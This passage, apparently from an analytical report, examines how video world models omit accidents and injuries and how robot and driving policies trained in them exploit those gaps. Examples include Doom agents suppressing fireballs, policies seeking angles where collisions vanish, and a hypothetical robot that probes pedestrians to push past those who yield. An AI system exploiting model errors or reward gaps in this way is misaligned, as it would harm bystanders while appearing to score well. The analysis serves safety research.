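Comparing dangerous actions with safe ones indicates more clearly what the better models have learned. For 72 of the dangerous cases, the team wrote a safe version that differed in one condition, such as shrimp that had been thawed and dried. Where Veo 3.1 rendered the scene and the action correctly in both versions, it showed an accident in 23.5 per cent of the dangerous cases and 2.9 per cent of the safe ones. So it distinguishes between them to some extent, but it leaves out most of the accidents.

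How many of the 909 cases involve an injured person is unknown, because Lai and colleagues give no such count. They sort the cases by type of hazard:

| Hazard | Cases |
|---|---|
| Heat or fire | 291 |
| Electricity | 236 |
| Impact or falling objects | 105 |
| Chemical reaction | 104 |
| Bursting or release of pressure | 82 |
| Crushing, pinching or entanglement | 64 |
| Laser or radiation | 27 |

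The 64 crushing cases sound the most likely to involve a human body, but what is crushed could also be the robot or an object. The template for each case has entries for the objects, their layout, the robot and its actions, but none for a bystander. It also requires visible consequences, such as steam, sparks and smoke. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that video models leave out fires and explosions, but only indirect evidence about injuries to people.

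### Robots that should drop the apple

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's optimism bias by taking a sequence of robot commands that completes a task and changing it so that the task should fail. For example, the robot's hand opens while it is still carrying an apple to a crate. The optimism bias is the proportion of these attempts in which the model predicts success anyway, as when it shows the apple arriving in the crate.

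Their explanation resembles the one from driving, because most datasets for robot learning consist of successful demonstrations. They suggest that a model's prediction has two ingredients:

p(film | scene, action) ∝ p(film | scene) × (influence of the action)

The model's prediction depends on what usually happens in such a scene and how much the particular command changes it. Suppose that, in the training data, an apple in a robot's hand reaches the crate 99 times for every time it falls. If the command to open the hand makes falling ten times as likely relative to arriving, the odds are still 99 to 10 in favour of the crate. The command therefore lowers the predicted chance of success only from 99 per cent to about 91 per cent.

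Yang and colleagues tested 12 configurations of robot world models and general video generators. They measured failure preservation, the percentage of attempts that should fail and do fail in the generated video. Scores ranged from 12.8 to 87.2 per cent, and nine were below 50. Wan 2.1 scored highest, but its score may overstate its ability. In an earlier pilot study, human judges found only 6.9 per cent of its clips physically plausible, and the team notes that a video can be too poor for anyone to recognise a success in it.

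Automated judges produced the main scores. The human evidence on optimism that the team discusses comes from the small pilot of four models, and its figures are inconsistent. The text gives one model, Happy Horse, an optimism bias of 62.1 per cent, while the table gives it 35.7. The table marks higher values as better, so the column may show resistance to the bias. If so, the table and text would agree on which models are more biased, but Happy Horse's bias would be 64.3 per cent, not 62.1. The pilot supports the claim that the bias exists but can't establish its size.

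None of these tasks involves people. The robots handle fruit, cloth and other objects, and the harm is a dropped apple or a failed grasp.

### From apples to people

The tests differ in what could come to harm and in what the judges looked for.

| Test | Who or what was at risk | What counted as a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dashcam accidents | Road users, with no breakdown by type | A visible collision |
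| Staged crossings | A dummy on a cart | A conflict that made braking the better choice |
| Paths set in advance | Generated vehicles and pedestrians | Movement along the assigned path |
| Lai and colleagues | Homes, laboratories and factories, with no count of injured people | The documented accident at about the right severity |
| Yang and colleagues | Fruit, cloth and other objects | A failed task when the commands should cause failure |

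None of these tests measured what a generated person does after being struck. A model could pass the collision test with a clip in which the car touches a pedestrian and the pedestrian walks on unharmed. None of the tests used Genie 3 or Genie 4. In each one, the model had to continue a scene from a fixed starting point, whereas an agent in training would keep responding to what the model generated.

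Models might make similar errors with people, because footage of serious injuries is rarer than footage of dropped fruit, and because people often do move out of the way, which makes a safe ending plausible almost until the moment of contact. But models are trained on far more video of people, including falls in sport and films, than of robots with apples. Only a direct test could show which of these factors matters more.

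### Missing data, weak physics or safeguards

A generated video may leave out an accident for at least three reasons. The training data may contain too few accidents, the model may be bad at predicting how bodies and objects behave, or the developer may have prevented it from showing harm.

Missing data is the explanation with the strongest evidence. The neutral model improved greatly after training on crashes, although the change in how errors were weighted may have contributed. MiraBench offers a cleaner comparison. After further training, mostly on successful demonstrations, the smaller version of a robot model called DreamDojo completed 92 per cent of its normal tasks, up from 14 per cent. It also became better at keeping objects intact and following simple physical rules, but its failure preservation fell from 48.7 to 23.1. Weak physics cannot explain this drop, because the model's physics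 had improved.

Weak physics may explain some of Vista's missing collisions. Baraldi and colleagues examined six scene generators and found cars that suddenly turned round, traffic lights that floated in the air and a blue car that appeared out of the back of a truck. On a scale from 1 to 4, automated judges gave Vista 2.3 for obeying physics, the lowest score of the six. Errors like these can remove a collision even if the generator isn't biased towards safe outcomes. A collision requires both vehicles to stay on course, so almost any random error will prevent one, while very few would cause one.

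A further experiment by Lai and colleagues shows that the models can draw many accidents that they fail to predict from the action alone. In 200 cases, the researchers added the outcome to the instruction, telling the model, for example, that the oil would catch fire. All six systems, including the four that had never completed the chain on their own, then showed the stated accident in at least 84 per cent of cases. The judges applied a looser standard here, because the accident only had to appear.

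This could mean they don't work out the consequence, or that training has taught them to prefer a mild ending unless someone asks for a different one. Lai and colleagues say their results don't show which explanation is correct.

### When a safeguard hides the harm

Video companies have good reasons to restrict violent images. Realistic footage of an injured person can distress viewers, and people can use it to deceive or harass. The same restrictions apply when the viewer is a robot in training.

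In the main ICAT experiment, Sora 2 refused 5,266 of 12,538 requests, or 42.0 per cent. Veo 3.1 refused 2.1 per cent, and Wan2.5, a system from Alibaba, refused 1.1 per cent. Lai and colleagues repeated refused requests until they had eight videos for every case, rewording the instruction in 214 cases, so the refusals don't lower Sora 2's main scores. When the team used only the first eight requests in their original wording and treated refusals as failures, Sora 2's success rate, given a correct scene and action, fell from 17.3 to 16.0 per cent.

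Refusals cannot be the main reason for the missing accidents. Three of the six systems ran on the researchers' own computers, with no filter to block or rewrite requests, and none of the three showed the right accident unprompted. But developers can also add safeguards earlier, by removing violent clips before training or by training the model to avoid graphic scenes, and these affect the model wherever it runs. Their effect on the output looks the same as that of a shortage of accident footage.

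Describing the harm in the prompt corrects the bias for many accidents, but systems also refuse more of these requests. When Lai and colleagues named the outcome, the six systems together refused 20.6 per cent of requests, compared with 11.2 per cent in the main experiment. They did not test injuries to people separately, and systems may well refuse to show those more often than sparks and smoke.

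A refusal is easier to notice than a softened film, which enters the robot's training as if it were evidence. But refusals can also mislead the robot, depending on how the training software handles them. Suppose the station robot drives at people in ten attempts. In seven, they step aside and the robot scores 0.76, as in the earlier example. In the other three, it would hit someone, and the video system refuses to continue. If the software discards those three attempts, the average for driving at people stays at 0.76, higher than the 0.60 for waiting. This is survivorship bias again, because the worst outcomes are missing from the data. If the software instead scores each refusal as −1, the average falls to 0.23, below the score for waiting.

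Counting refusals as failures would therefore discourage the robot from hitting people, but only where the filter recognises the danger. It would also penalise harmless actions that happen to trigger the filter, and would miss harms that the model renders as mild. A better safeguard might hide the blood but still show the robot that it struck the woman, that she fell and that she did not get up. The robot needs that information to learn, and a filter that blocks every image of an injured person removes it along with the blood.

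## When does a learner tell a person from an obstacle?

A robot may steer around a woman in a station for any of several reasons, and its route can look the same in each case. The reasons differ in which facts about her would have changed the route. Sorting them by those facts gives four ways a policy can treat a person.

| She figures as | Facts about her that can change the robot's choice | In the station hall |
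|---|---|---|
| Scenery | None | She sits on a distant bench, and the robot would take the same path if the bench were empty |
| Obstacle | Where she is and how she will move | The robot goes around her as it would go around a luggage trolley |
| Instrument | What she can do for the task | The robot waits at the lift until she presses the button |
| Someone whose interests count | How things turn out for her | The robot loses three seconds so that she can catch her train, although the delay gains it nothing |

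These categories describe how the policy treats people, and the same woman can move from one to another as she gets up from the bench and crosses the hall. They also overlap. Commuters treat strangers as obstacles when they squeeze past them and as instruments when they ask for directions. But most commuters would not knock someone over to save a few seconds, even if nobody would ever find out. The question is whether training gives the robot any reason to hold back too.

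### A woman and a moving pillar

Every policy has to ignore most of its sensor data. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a dishwashing robot, which needs to know where the dishes are and how dirty they are but can ignore the wallpaper. Researchers use the term *state abstraction* for grouping situations that the agent can treat alike.

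*Bisimulation* is an exact rule for deciding which situations belong together. In the definition given in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states s and s′ may share a group only if, for every action a,

r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

and, for every group C,

Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | s′, a), summed over the states u in C

The first line requires each action to bring the same immediate reward in both states. The second requires each action to have the same probability, from both states, of leading to each group of next states. The next states can look completely different as long as they fall into the same groups. A robot sees frames, not states, so *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to histories, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far.

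In one such history, a woman crosses in front of the robot at walking pace. In another, a pillar on a motorised base, as wide as she is, crosses on the same path at the same speed. The designer has set the same penalty for hitting either, and either collision would delay the robot equally. Any given action therefore leads to the same chance of contact, the same penalty and the same later prospects in both histories, so they meet both conditions.

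The best action is therefore also the same in both histories, so if driving on is best in front of the pillar, it is also best in front of the woman. With one step left before time runs out, each action is worth its immediate reward, which is equal in the two histories. With two steps left, each action brings equal reward now and equal chances of reaching each group, and within a group the last step is worth the same. Repeating this argument backwards, one step at a time, covers an attempt of any length.

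A robot that collides with a person may knock her down and break her wrist, while one that collides with a pillar may dent its casing. The images of the two outcomes differ, but the learner can still group them together if the same rewards follow. In that case, her injury makes no difference to the robot's training.

Real people rarely behave like pillars. The woman might jump back, shout, or fetch a guard who switches the robot off, and any of these could break the equivalence between her and the pillar. A reward maximiser would then have a reason to tell them apart, but only because she moves differently or because hitting her brings a guard, so it would be treating her as a more complicated obstacle.

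Exact equivalence is also fragile. A penalty of 20 for the woman and 19.9 for the pillar would put them in separate groups. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) therefore uses a *bisimulation metric*, which measures how far apart two states are by adding the difference in reward to the difference in what happens next. In simplified form,

distance(s, s′) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c × (distance between the next-state distributions) ]

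where c is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If only the penalties differ, the woman and the pillar are at most 0.1 apart, and an agent with limited capacity would lose very little by treating them as the same thing.

Bisimulation permits this merging but doesn't require it. Freed and colleagues point out that a representation that keeps every history separate also satisfies the definition. Their method trains a compressed internal state to predict the reward and the next internal state, without reconstructing the image. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the best solutions group histories by bisimulation, but this does not imply that the network will discard irrelevant detail. A limit on how much the internal state can hold pushes the network to discard it.

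Discarding detail can keep a model small. In simulated robot-arm tasks set in real indoor scenes, the method performed about as well as a version of DreamerV3, a leading world-model agent, with less than a third of the learned parameters. Freed and colleagues give the leaves on roadside trees as an example of detail that a self-driving car need not track. Similarly, a robot in a station would not need to track a bystander who never affects its reward.

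### Knowing the difference and acting on it

One reply is that few robots now learn to see from scratch. Developers often start with a network trained on huge numbers of images, which can already tell a woman from a pillar. SIMA 2, for instance, began as a Gemini model. Such a network may well keep the distinction through later training, even if the reward doesn't depend on it.

That is probably right about what the network represents, but a policy also needs a link from the representation to the action. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that this link can be weak in two robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from the network's internal activity which object the instruction named. The probe was right almost every time, both before and after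 fine-tuning, although the policies often went for the wrong object.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by changing the wording of instructions and tracing the effects through the network. It finds that the network contains information that the policy's usual behaviour doesn't fully reflect.

Both studies concern objects named in an instruction, so they show only that a network can represent a distinction without reliably acting on it. Those policies were supposed to use the information. A policy is even less likely to act on the difference between the woman and the pillar if its reward treats them alike, because that reward does not encourage it to use the difference.

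A simplified policy makes this easier to see. Let its preference for a detour be

preference = b × (something is in the way) + k × (it is a person)

The pretrained network supplies the two facts in brackets, and training sets the weights b and k. Suppose the policy starts with a positive k, a habit of giving people extra room. If a detour around the pillar is already worthwhile, so is one around the woman, and the habit gains nothing. Otherwise, the habit slows the robot whenever it meets a person, so training tends to reduce k. The habit is most likely to survive where it doesn't slow the robot, or where training ends before removing it.

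Better knowledge of people need not help either. A pickpocket follows his victim's attention closely, and uses what he learns to choose his moment.

### When a detour pays

Return to the robot with the woman in its path. It can drive on or take a detour that certainly avoids her. Four numbers decide which choice earns more in the generated world:

- p is the real chance of contact if the robot drives on.
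- q is the share of those contacts that the world model shows.
- C is the penalty for a contact.
- d is the cost of the detour.

Driving on brings an expected penalty of p × q × C, because training can penalise only the contacts that appear in the film. The detour costs d. A reward maximiser therefore takes the detour if

p × q × C > d

If p = 0.5, C = 20 and d = 3, with the penalty and the detour both measured in seconds of delay, the left side is 10q, so the robot takes the detour only if q exceeds 0.3.

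| Share of contacts shown (q) | Expected penalty in training | Choice | Expected penalty if every contact counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | Detour | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | Detour | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | Either | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2 | Drive on | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | Drive on | 10 |

These numbers are invented. The percentages in published tests of missing accidents can't be used as values of q, because none of those tests measured how often a model shows a robot hitting a person.

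A small change in the world model can reverse the robot's behaviour. A perfect maximiser always takes the detour at q = 0.31 and never takes it at q = 0.29. The designer can compensate for missing contacts by raising the penalty C, unless the model shows no contacts at all. If it shows one contact in ten, C has to exceed 60.

The scorer can also miss contacts that the film shows. If it detects 60 per cent of them, the robot's expected penalty falls to 6q, and the detour is worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.5.

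If C is 0, the left side is 0 whatever q is, so the robot drives on whenever the detour takes any extra time. Even if a perfect world model showed the woman falling and a crowd gathering round her, the update would still favour the faster route.

The robot might keep clear of her even then, because collisions can slow it down. If each collision delayed it by 8 seconds, driving on would delay it by 0.5 × 8 = 4 seconds on average, so the 3-second detour would be faster. If each collision delayed it by only 4 seconds, the average would fall to 2 seconds, and driving on would be faster. The severity of her injury would affect its choice only if worse injuries caused longer delays.

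In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) come close to this case using CARLA, an ordinary driving simulator. They removed the penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, and let episodes continue after such collisions. Across three reward designs, between 27 and 34 per cent of the most recent training episodes contained at least one such collision. Two of the designs still rewarded scenes that a vision-language model rated as safe, so those rewards still depended partly on people's safety. They counted these collisions only in this experiment, so the effect of removing the penalty is unknown.

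A sceptic might say that a penalty is all that "counting" could ever mean for such a learner. If her interests carried a weight w and a collision did her harm H, the rule would become

p × q × (C + w × H) > d

and w × H looks like just another penalty. For this one decision, the sceptic is right, because a large enough C gives the same route. The two come apart when harm and contact do. The robot might block the woman's way without touching her, so that she misses her train. C doesn't apply, since there was no contact, but H is still greater than zero. A light brush against her coat triggers C and does her almost no harm. A rule about contact covers her interests only where contact and harm go together.

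### How a policy finds the gaps

So far q has been a fixed number, which assumes that the model leaves out contacts equally often in every situation. But it may leave out nearly all of them from one angle and almost none from another, and the robot can choose its angle.

An agent could drive at the woman in ten ways, differing in speed and direction, each with a real contact chance of 0.5. For nine of them, the world model shows 90 per cent of contacts. For the tenth, perhaps a fast approach from the side, she usually fades from the picture, and the model shows only 10 per cent. The average q is 0.82, far above the threshold of 0.3, but the best policy in this generated world is still to drive at her using the tenth approach. It loses the agent 1 point, compared with 3 for the detour and 9 for each of the other approaches.

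Training can lead the policy to the flaw without any part of the system looking for it. Some early attempts will happen to come from that side, score above the average and become more frequent. The policy then trains more in the region where the model is most wrong. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that when a policy trains inside a world model, the generated experience follows the current policy, and errors compound along the paths it takes.

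In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. A second network, the agent, then practised inside the imitation. It scored one point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute of play.

In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could sometimes extinguish it by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Unusually, the agent could read the imitation's internal memory as well as its output, which gave it more information to exploit than a robot that receives only generated frames would have.

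Ha and Schmidhuber also varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the predictions are. They then tested the trained agents in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, longer than the agents with nearly perfect scores in the imitation. At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to dodge or exploit. This resembles a station in which q is close to 0 everywhere. Putting out fireballs is more like the approach from the side, because the danger disappears only if the agent moves a certain way.

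More randomness helped because a trick that works only some of the time is less useful. Likewise, if the woman in the station faded from the picture at random, regardless of what the robot did, the robot could not pick out the attempts in which she would vanish, and its choice would depend on the average q. A policy can exploit a gap when the gap depends on something the policy controls.

Newer video models have the same weakness. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained world models for a robot arm that handles a bowl, toy food, blocks and a towel. The most common error of a model trained on human demonstrations was "hallucinated success", in which it predicted that a failed grasp would succeed. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve policies inside the models and tested them on the real arm. Training in the demonstration-based model gave smaller gains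 and became unstable, and real success rates fell as the policies exploited failures that the model had missed. Training in a model built from the robot's own unsupervised play, which included many slips and collisions, raised real success rates by up to 65 per cent.

The harm in these experiments was a lost game or a dropped carrot. No comparable experiment with generated people is known, so it is a prediction that a policy would seek out the approaches in which an injured person vanishes. The prediction is worth taking seriously because the learning rule has no special treatment for people, so a missing injury raises the score in the same way as a missing fireball.

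### How much error is safe?

One might hope that a good enough world model would leave nothing to exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition of exploitation and shows how little room there is for this hope. Write J for the expected total reward of a policy. A learned model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

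The station meets this definition when q = 0.2. The detour scores −3 in both worlds, but driving on scores −10 in reality and −2 in the generated world, so the ranking is reversed.

The paper proves that if a model's ranking of policies differs at all from the real one, the model strictly reverses the order of some pair of policies. The proof excludes models that score every policy equally, and it requires a set of policies whose action probabilities can vary smoothly. Reversals exist even among nearly optimal policies. But the theorem covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't show that training will find the reversed pair or that the reversal will involve a person rather than, for example, two equally harmless routes past a kiosk.

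A further result gives conditions under which reversals stay small. If each step earns between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed a chosen size ε as long as the agent's planning horizon, in steps, is no longer than

H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

(Here H is a number of steps, not the harm above.) The error δ is the largest gap between the true and predicted probabilities of what comes next, over all situations and actions. Suppose a single step decides whether the robot hits the woman. The true probability that it does is 0.5, but the model predicts 0.1, as it would with q = 0.2. Then δ is at least 0.4, even if every other prediction is perfect. For ε = 1, the largest possible reward for a single step, the guarantee holds for only about 2.6 steps. At several decisions a second, that is less than a second of driving.

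The same paper shows that any case of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a faulty reward in the true world. In the detour rule, for example, only the product of q and C matters, so a model that shows a fifth of the contacts, with a penalty of 20, leads to the same choice as a perfect model with a penalty of 4. Training the robot in a world that hides most collisions therefore has the same effect as lowering the penalty.

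### Corrections, and what they would need

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop policies from exploiting a model's errors. Each would be harder to apply to injured people than to dropped carrots, and none would help if C were 0.

One way to reduce errors is to keep the generated video short. *WoVR* (2026) starts each attempt near a decisive moment, such as a grasp, so errors have less time to build up. This should help when mistakes accumulate over a long scene. It would help less with collisions, which driving models left out even in very short predictions.

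*HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to estimate how reliable each eight-frame generated video clip is, and adjusts the reward accordingly. The network learns by comparing generated clips with recordings of the same actions, including failed attempts. For a robot in a crowd, the most important recordings would be those of it running into people.

Developers can also keep correcting the world model as the policy changes. A fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed policy visits, so World-VLA-Loop, described in the survey of video models, feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the model. If the policy has learned to drive at people from the side, the model needs footage of those encounters. Developers couldn't responsibly stage them with passers-by, but they could film some of them with a dummy like the one in the Wisconsin trials.

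MOReL, an older approach from 2020, makes the agent pessimistic by ending the attempt wherever the model is uncertain, so the agent learns to avoid such places. This could protect people in situations that are rare in the model's training data, provided that the model's uncertainty is detected. Survivorship bias can prevent this by making the model confidently predict a safe ending to a dangerous scene.

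## What have agents learned among simulated people?

Researchers have trained agents among scripted pedestrians, recorded crowds and copies of the agents themselves. Some of these agents behave in ways that look considerate, such as a robot backing out of a doorway or a car stopping for someone at a crosswalk. An agent might do this out of regard for people, but it might also do it to avoid contact that would leave it worse off. Or it might be *coordinating*, which means fitting its movements to other people's because the task goes better that way. Avoidance and coordination are enough to explain the main results so far, hardly any of which involve generated people.

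### Driving policies trained in world models

A driving policy trained in a video world model by comma.ai, a driver-assistance software company, has already steered cars on real roads. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings of driving to generate the view from a moving car. They then trained the policy in the generated streets.

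This training used no reward. At each moment, the world model also predicted the path a human driver would take from the car's current position, and the policy learned to match it. Nothing penalised the policy for hitting a pedestrian, so it could learn to avoid people only by copying drivers who do.

The method also introduces a form of survivorship bias. The world model receives two seconds of past driving and one second of video from later in the same recording, and generates what happens between them. Goff and colleagues do this so that the predicted path leads back to a sensible position after the policy makes a mistake. But every generated scene then has to end as a recorded drive did, and recorded drives nearly always end safely. If the policy swerved towards a cyclist, the model would have to generate frames leading back to a street where the cyclist is still riding. A policy that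 maximised a reward could exploit this. A policy trained to imitate people has less to gain from it, because it learns to copy the human path whether or not the generated video shows a collision.

In a separate simulator, the world-model policy passed all 24 lane-keeping tests and 19 of 20 lane-change tests. A policy trained only on recordings passed 5 of the lane-keeping tests and 8 of the lane-change tests. About 500 drivers then used the world-model policy and one trained in a simpler simulator over roughly two months. Both policies only steered while a conventional cruise control set the speed, so neither controlled whether the car slowed down for someone on a crossing. Goff and colleagues measured how often drivers kept the system switched on, but did not test how it behaved around pedestrians.

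Other companies have since used reinforcement learning inside world models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that after this training a driving policy collided less often, completed more scenarios and came less close to hitting things, as measured by time to collision. Its illustrated example is a parked vehicle blocking the road. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a similar training system, but its only results for the trained policy are favourable impressions from the company's own road testers. It also describes the rewards in RoXDrive, a published method, which cover safety, progress, comfort and staying centred in the lane. A policy could do well on all of these measures while treating a pedestrian the same way as a parked van.

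*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closer to addressing how agents treat people. It trains driving models on scenes where pedestrians emerge from hidden positions, and mainly measures the share of runs without a pedestrian collision. Every half second, a renderer redraws the camera images from the car's new position. A rule-based expert supplies the plan the policy should have followed in each situation it reached. The policy learns from these corrections, so it learns the expert's way of avoiding people. Because the measure counts only collisions, a run in which a pedestrian had to jump back to avoid the car would still count as collision-free.

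None of these driving studies tested whether a policy treats people differently when the world model leaves out injuries. Most of the evidence comes from older kinds of simulated people.

### Crowds that give way

Early crowd robots were too cautious. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem, which arises when a robot predicts each pedestrian's path separately. The further ahead the robot predicts, the less certain its predictions become, until the places someone might occupy fill the whole space. The robot then finds no safe route and stops.

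People cross the same hall without trouble because they make room for one another. Trautman and Krause therefore argued that a robot should count on this cooperation when it plans, and predict how people will move in response to the robot. Later models learned such responses from simulated crowds. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018), for example, presents a model of how people react to the robot and to one another, which learns which people matter most to the robot's next move.

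But a robot that expects people to make room might learn to push through them. Suppose the station robot trains in a crowd where a share u of people ignore it and everyone else steps aside in time. If it drives on, it hits half of those who ignore it. With the same penalty and detour as before, worth 20 and 3 seconds of delay, driving on costs an average of

u × 0.5 × 20 = 10u

seconds. The detour pays only if u is above 0.3. If everyone gives way, the robot never experiences the penalty, however large the designer makes it.

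No direct test of this prediction appears to have been published. Such a test would train the same policy twice, once in a crowd that always yields and once in a mixed crowd, and then compare how the two versions approach people who have not seen the robot. Researchers have long recognised the underlying problem. *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies* (2021) notes that existing methods usually give every pedestrian the same avoidance rule, and trains its robot with several rules. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (2023) adds tests in which people are aggressive or distracted.

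A collision count also leaves out near misses in which a pedestrian has to jump clear, so more realistic pedestrians can make a driving policy look safer. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) trains simulated pedestrians with human-like limits on perception and movement. These pedestrians reproduce ten documented features of how people cross roads, and are in fewer collisions than the standard walkers in the driving simulator CARLA. A driving policy trained among them would therefore probably incur fewer penalties for the same aggressive driving.

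### Crowds that cannot react

Pedestrians replayed from recordings can't react to a robot, so the robot must do all the avoiding. *A comparative evaluation of machine learning methods for robot navigation* (2020) tested a virtual robot among crowds replayed from security camera recordings of Grand Central Station in New York. A policy trained by reinforcement learning was among the fastest methods tested and had significantly fewer collisions.

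In *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021) trained a driving policy under the same simplifying assumption, that nothing the car does affects anyone else. The policy still drove well in traffic that did react, and ranked first on the CARLA leaderboard at the time.

A robot study also supports this approach. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extracted pedestrians' paths from ordinary walking videos and replayed them around a simulated robot. The robot received only a map of where it could drive and the positions of nearby people, not images. It succeeded in 81.2 per cent of runs on an independent benchmark, compared with 75.0 per cent for the best competing method. The trained policy then succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a real robot without further training.

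A policy can learn useful avoidance behaviour from people who never respond to it. But a robot trained this way may be too hesitant, because it never learns that a person will usually make room. Recordings also show how people behave around each other rather than around robots. *Learning Strategies For Successful Crowd Navigation* (2024) argues that such behaviour is unlikely to carry over to encounters with robots, and that training should use recordings of people meeting actual robots.

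These policies treat people as moving objects to avoid. Designers can also make a robot respond to the type of object. *Enhancing Navigational Safety in Crowded Environments using Semantic-Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Navigation* (2021) trains a robot to change its driving style according to what it meets. Such a robot would treat the woman differently from the moving pillar, but keeping farther away from objects labelled "person" is still a way of avoiding them.

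### The robot that made way

Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated four-legged robot in *Habitat 3.0*, a simulator of homes in which robots share rooms with animated human figures. The robot had to find a humanoid and follow it at a distance of one to two metres, while the humanoid took the shortest path from one random point to the next. The robot learned to behave considerately, backing up when the humanoid approached and making way in narrow spaces, although nobody had programmed these movements.

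The task gives the robot reasons to do this. A collision ends the attempt, so the robot can't keep following the humanoid. If the humanoid is coming through a doorway, the robot has to move back to keep the required distance. Puig and colleagues also tested a scripted robot that approached the humanoid when it was far away and reversed when it was closer than 1.5 metres. Collisions ended 52 per cent of the scripted robot's attempts and 51 per cent of the trained robot's.

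About half of the trained robot's attempts ended with it hitting the person it was following. Puig and colleagues describe the robot yielding to the person and show it on video, but do not report how often this happened. The experiment shows that a robot can discover how to make way for a person as part of a following task, but not that it would make way for someone it had no need to follow.

*Robots Ask the Way* (2026) has since extended the simulator to several people. They usually avoid the robot, but each has a 25 per cent chance of ignoring it for a whole attempt, which the designers added so that the robot would learn to yield. The robot has a reason to be careful with everyone only while it cannot tell who is ignoring it. Because a person who ignores the robot does so for the whole attempt, a policy with memory could drive towards people to see who moves, brake only for those who don't,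 and push past the rest.

### Real people as partners

In another task that Puig and colleagues tested with real people, a robot and a partner tidy a simulated house by moving two objects to their proper places. A robot trained with a single learned partner completed 98.5 per cent of its tasks with that partner, but only 50.9 per cent in a wider test where most partners were unfamiliar. A robot trained with three scripted partners, who took on different parts of the work, completed 71.8 per cent in the wider test.

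Then 30 people took the partner's role, controlling a humanoid from a computer. They completed every task with both robots. Relative to a person working alone, efficiency was 134 per cent with the robot trained with one partner and 123 per cent with the other robot, but the difference in completion time between the two robots was not statistically significant.

The results improved because the people adapted to the robot. Puig and colleagues observed that participants worked out what it was doing and changed their plans or moved aside to let it pass. The robots still collided with participants' on-screen figures in 12 and 13 per cent of attempts, but no one could be hurt. A test with real people can therefore make a robot look more cooperative than it is, because the people also adapt to it. The test covered only the tidying task, not the one in which the robot had learned to make way.

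The earlier study *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows why the choice of training partner matters. It used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and score points together by delivering soup. Some agents trained with copies of themselves (*self-play*), and others trained with a model that imitated recorded human players.

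The self-play agents did very well with their own copies, but significantly worse with the human model than agents trained to play with it. The same pattern appeared with real players, though less strongly. Two copies can settle on any habit that works, such as always passing on the left, and come to depend on it, but a human partner has never learned that habit. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistakes help the agent, but in a shared kitchen, both players lose points when one makes a mistake.

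The agents trained with the human model did better because they adapted to how people play. But both cooks receive the same score, so an agent earns points by making room for a partner who is carrying soup. The score rewards coordination and doesn't account for the human player's comfort, so it would favour leaving her stuck in a corner if that produced more soup.

Later research has continued to train agents to work with unfamiliar partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) automatically chooses kitchen layouts for training. Choosing them by the agents' score led to better results with a simulated human in all five test layouts than choosing them by how far the agents fell short of their best possible score. These results don't show how an agent would treat a real person when cooperation didn't benefit the agent.

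### Traffic made of copies

Self-play has worked especially well in driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gigaflow, a simulator in which one neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. The network trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any human driving data. The agents learned to take turns where lanes merge, resolve gridlock and drive on crowded roads shared with pedestrians.

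When all agents were set to drive cautiously, they averaged 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The network also outperformed the best earlier systems on three simulated driving benchmarks that it had not trained on, including ones built from recordings of real traffic.

Gigaflow models pedestrians as small vehicles with the footprint of a person. They move by the same equations as cars, so they can't step sideways. Those equations give agents of every size a top speed of between about 13 and 30 metres a second. The simulator detects collisions but doesn't simulate what follows, so pedestrians don't fall over when they are hit. *SHRED* (2026) has since given pedestrians their own rewards, goals and way of moving.

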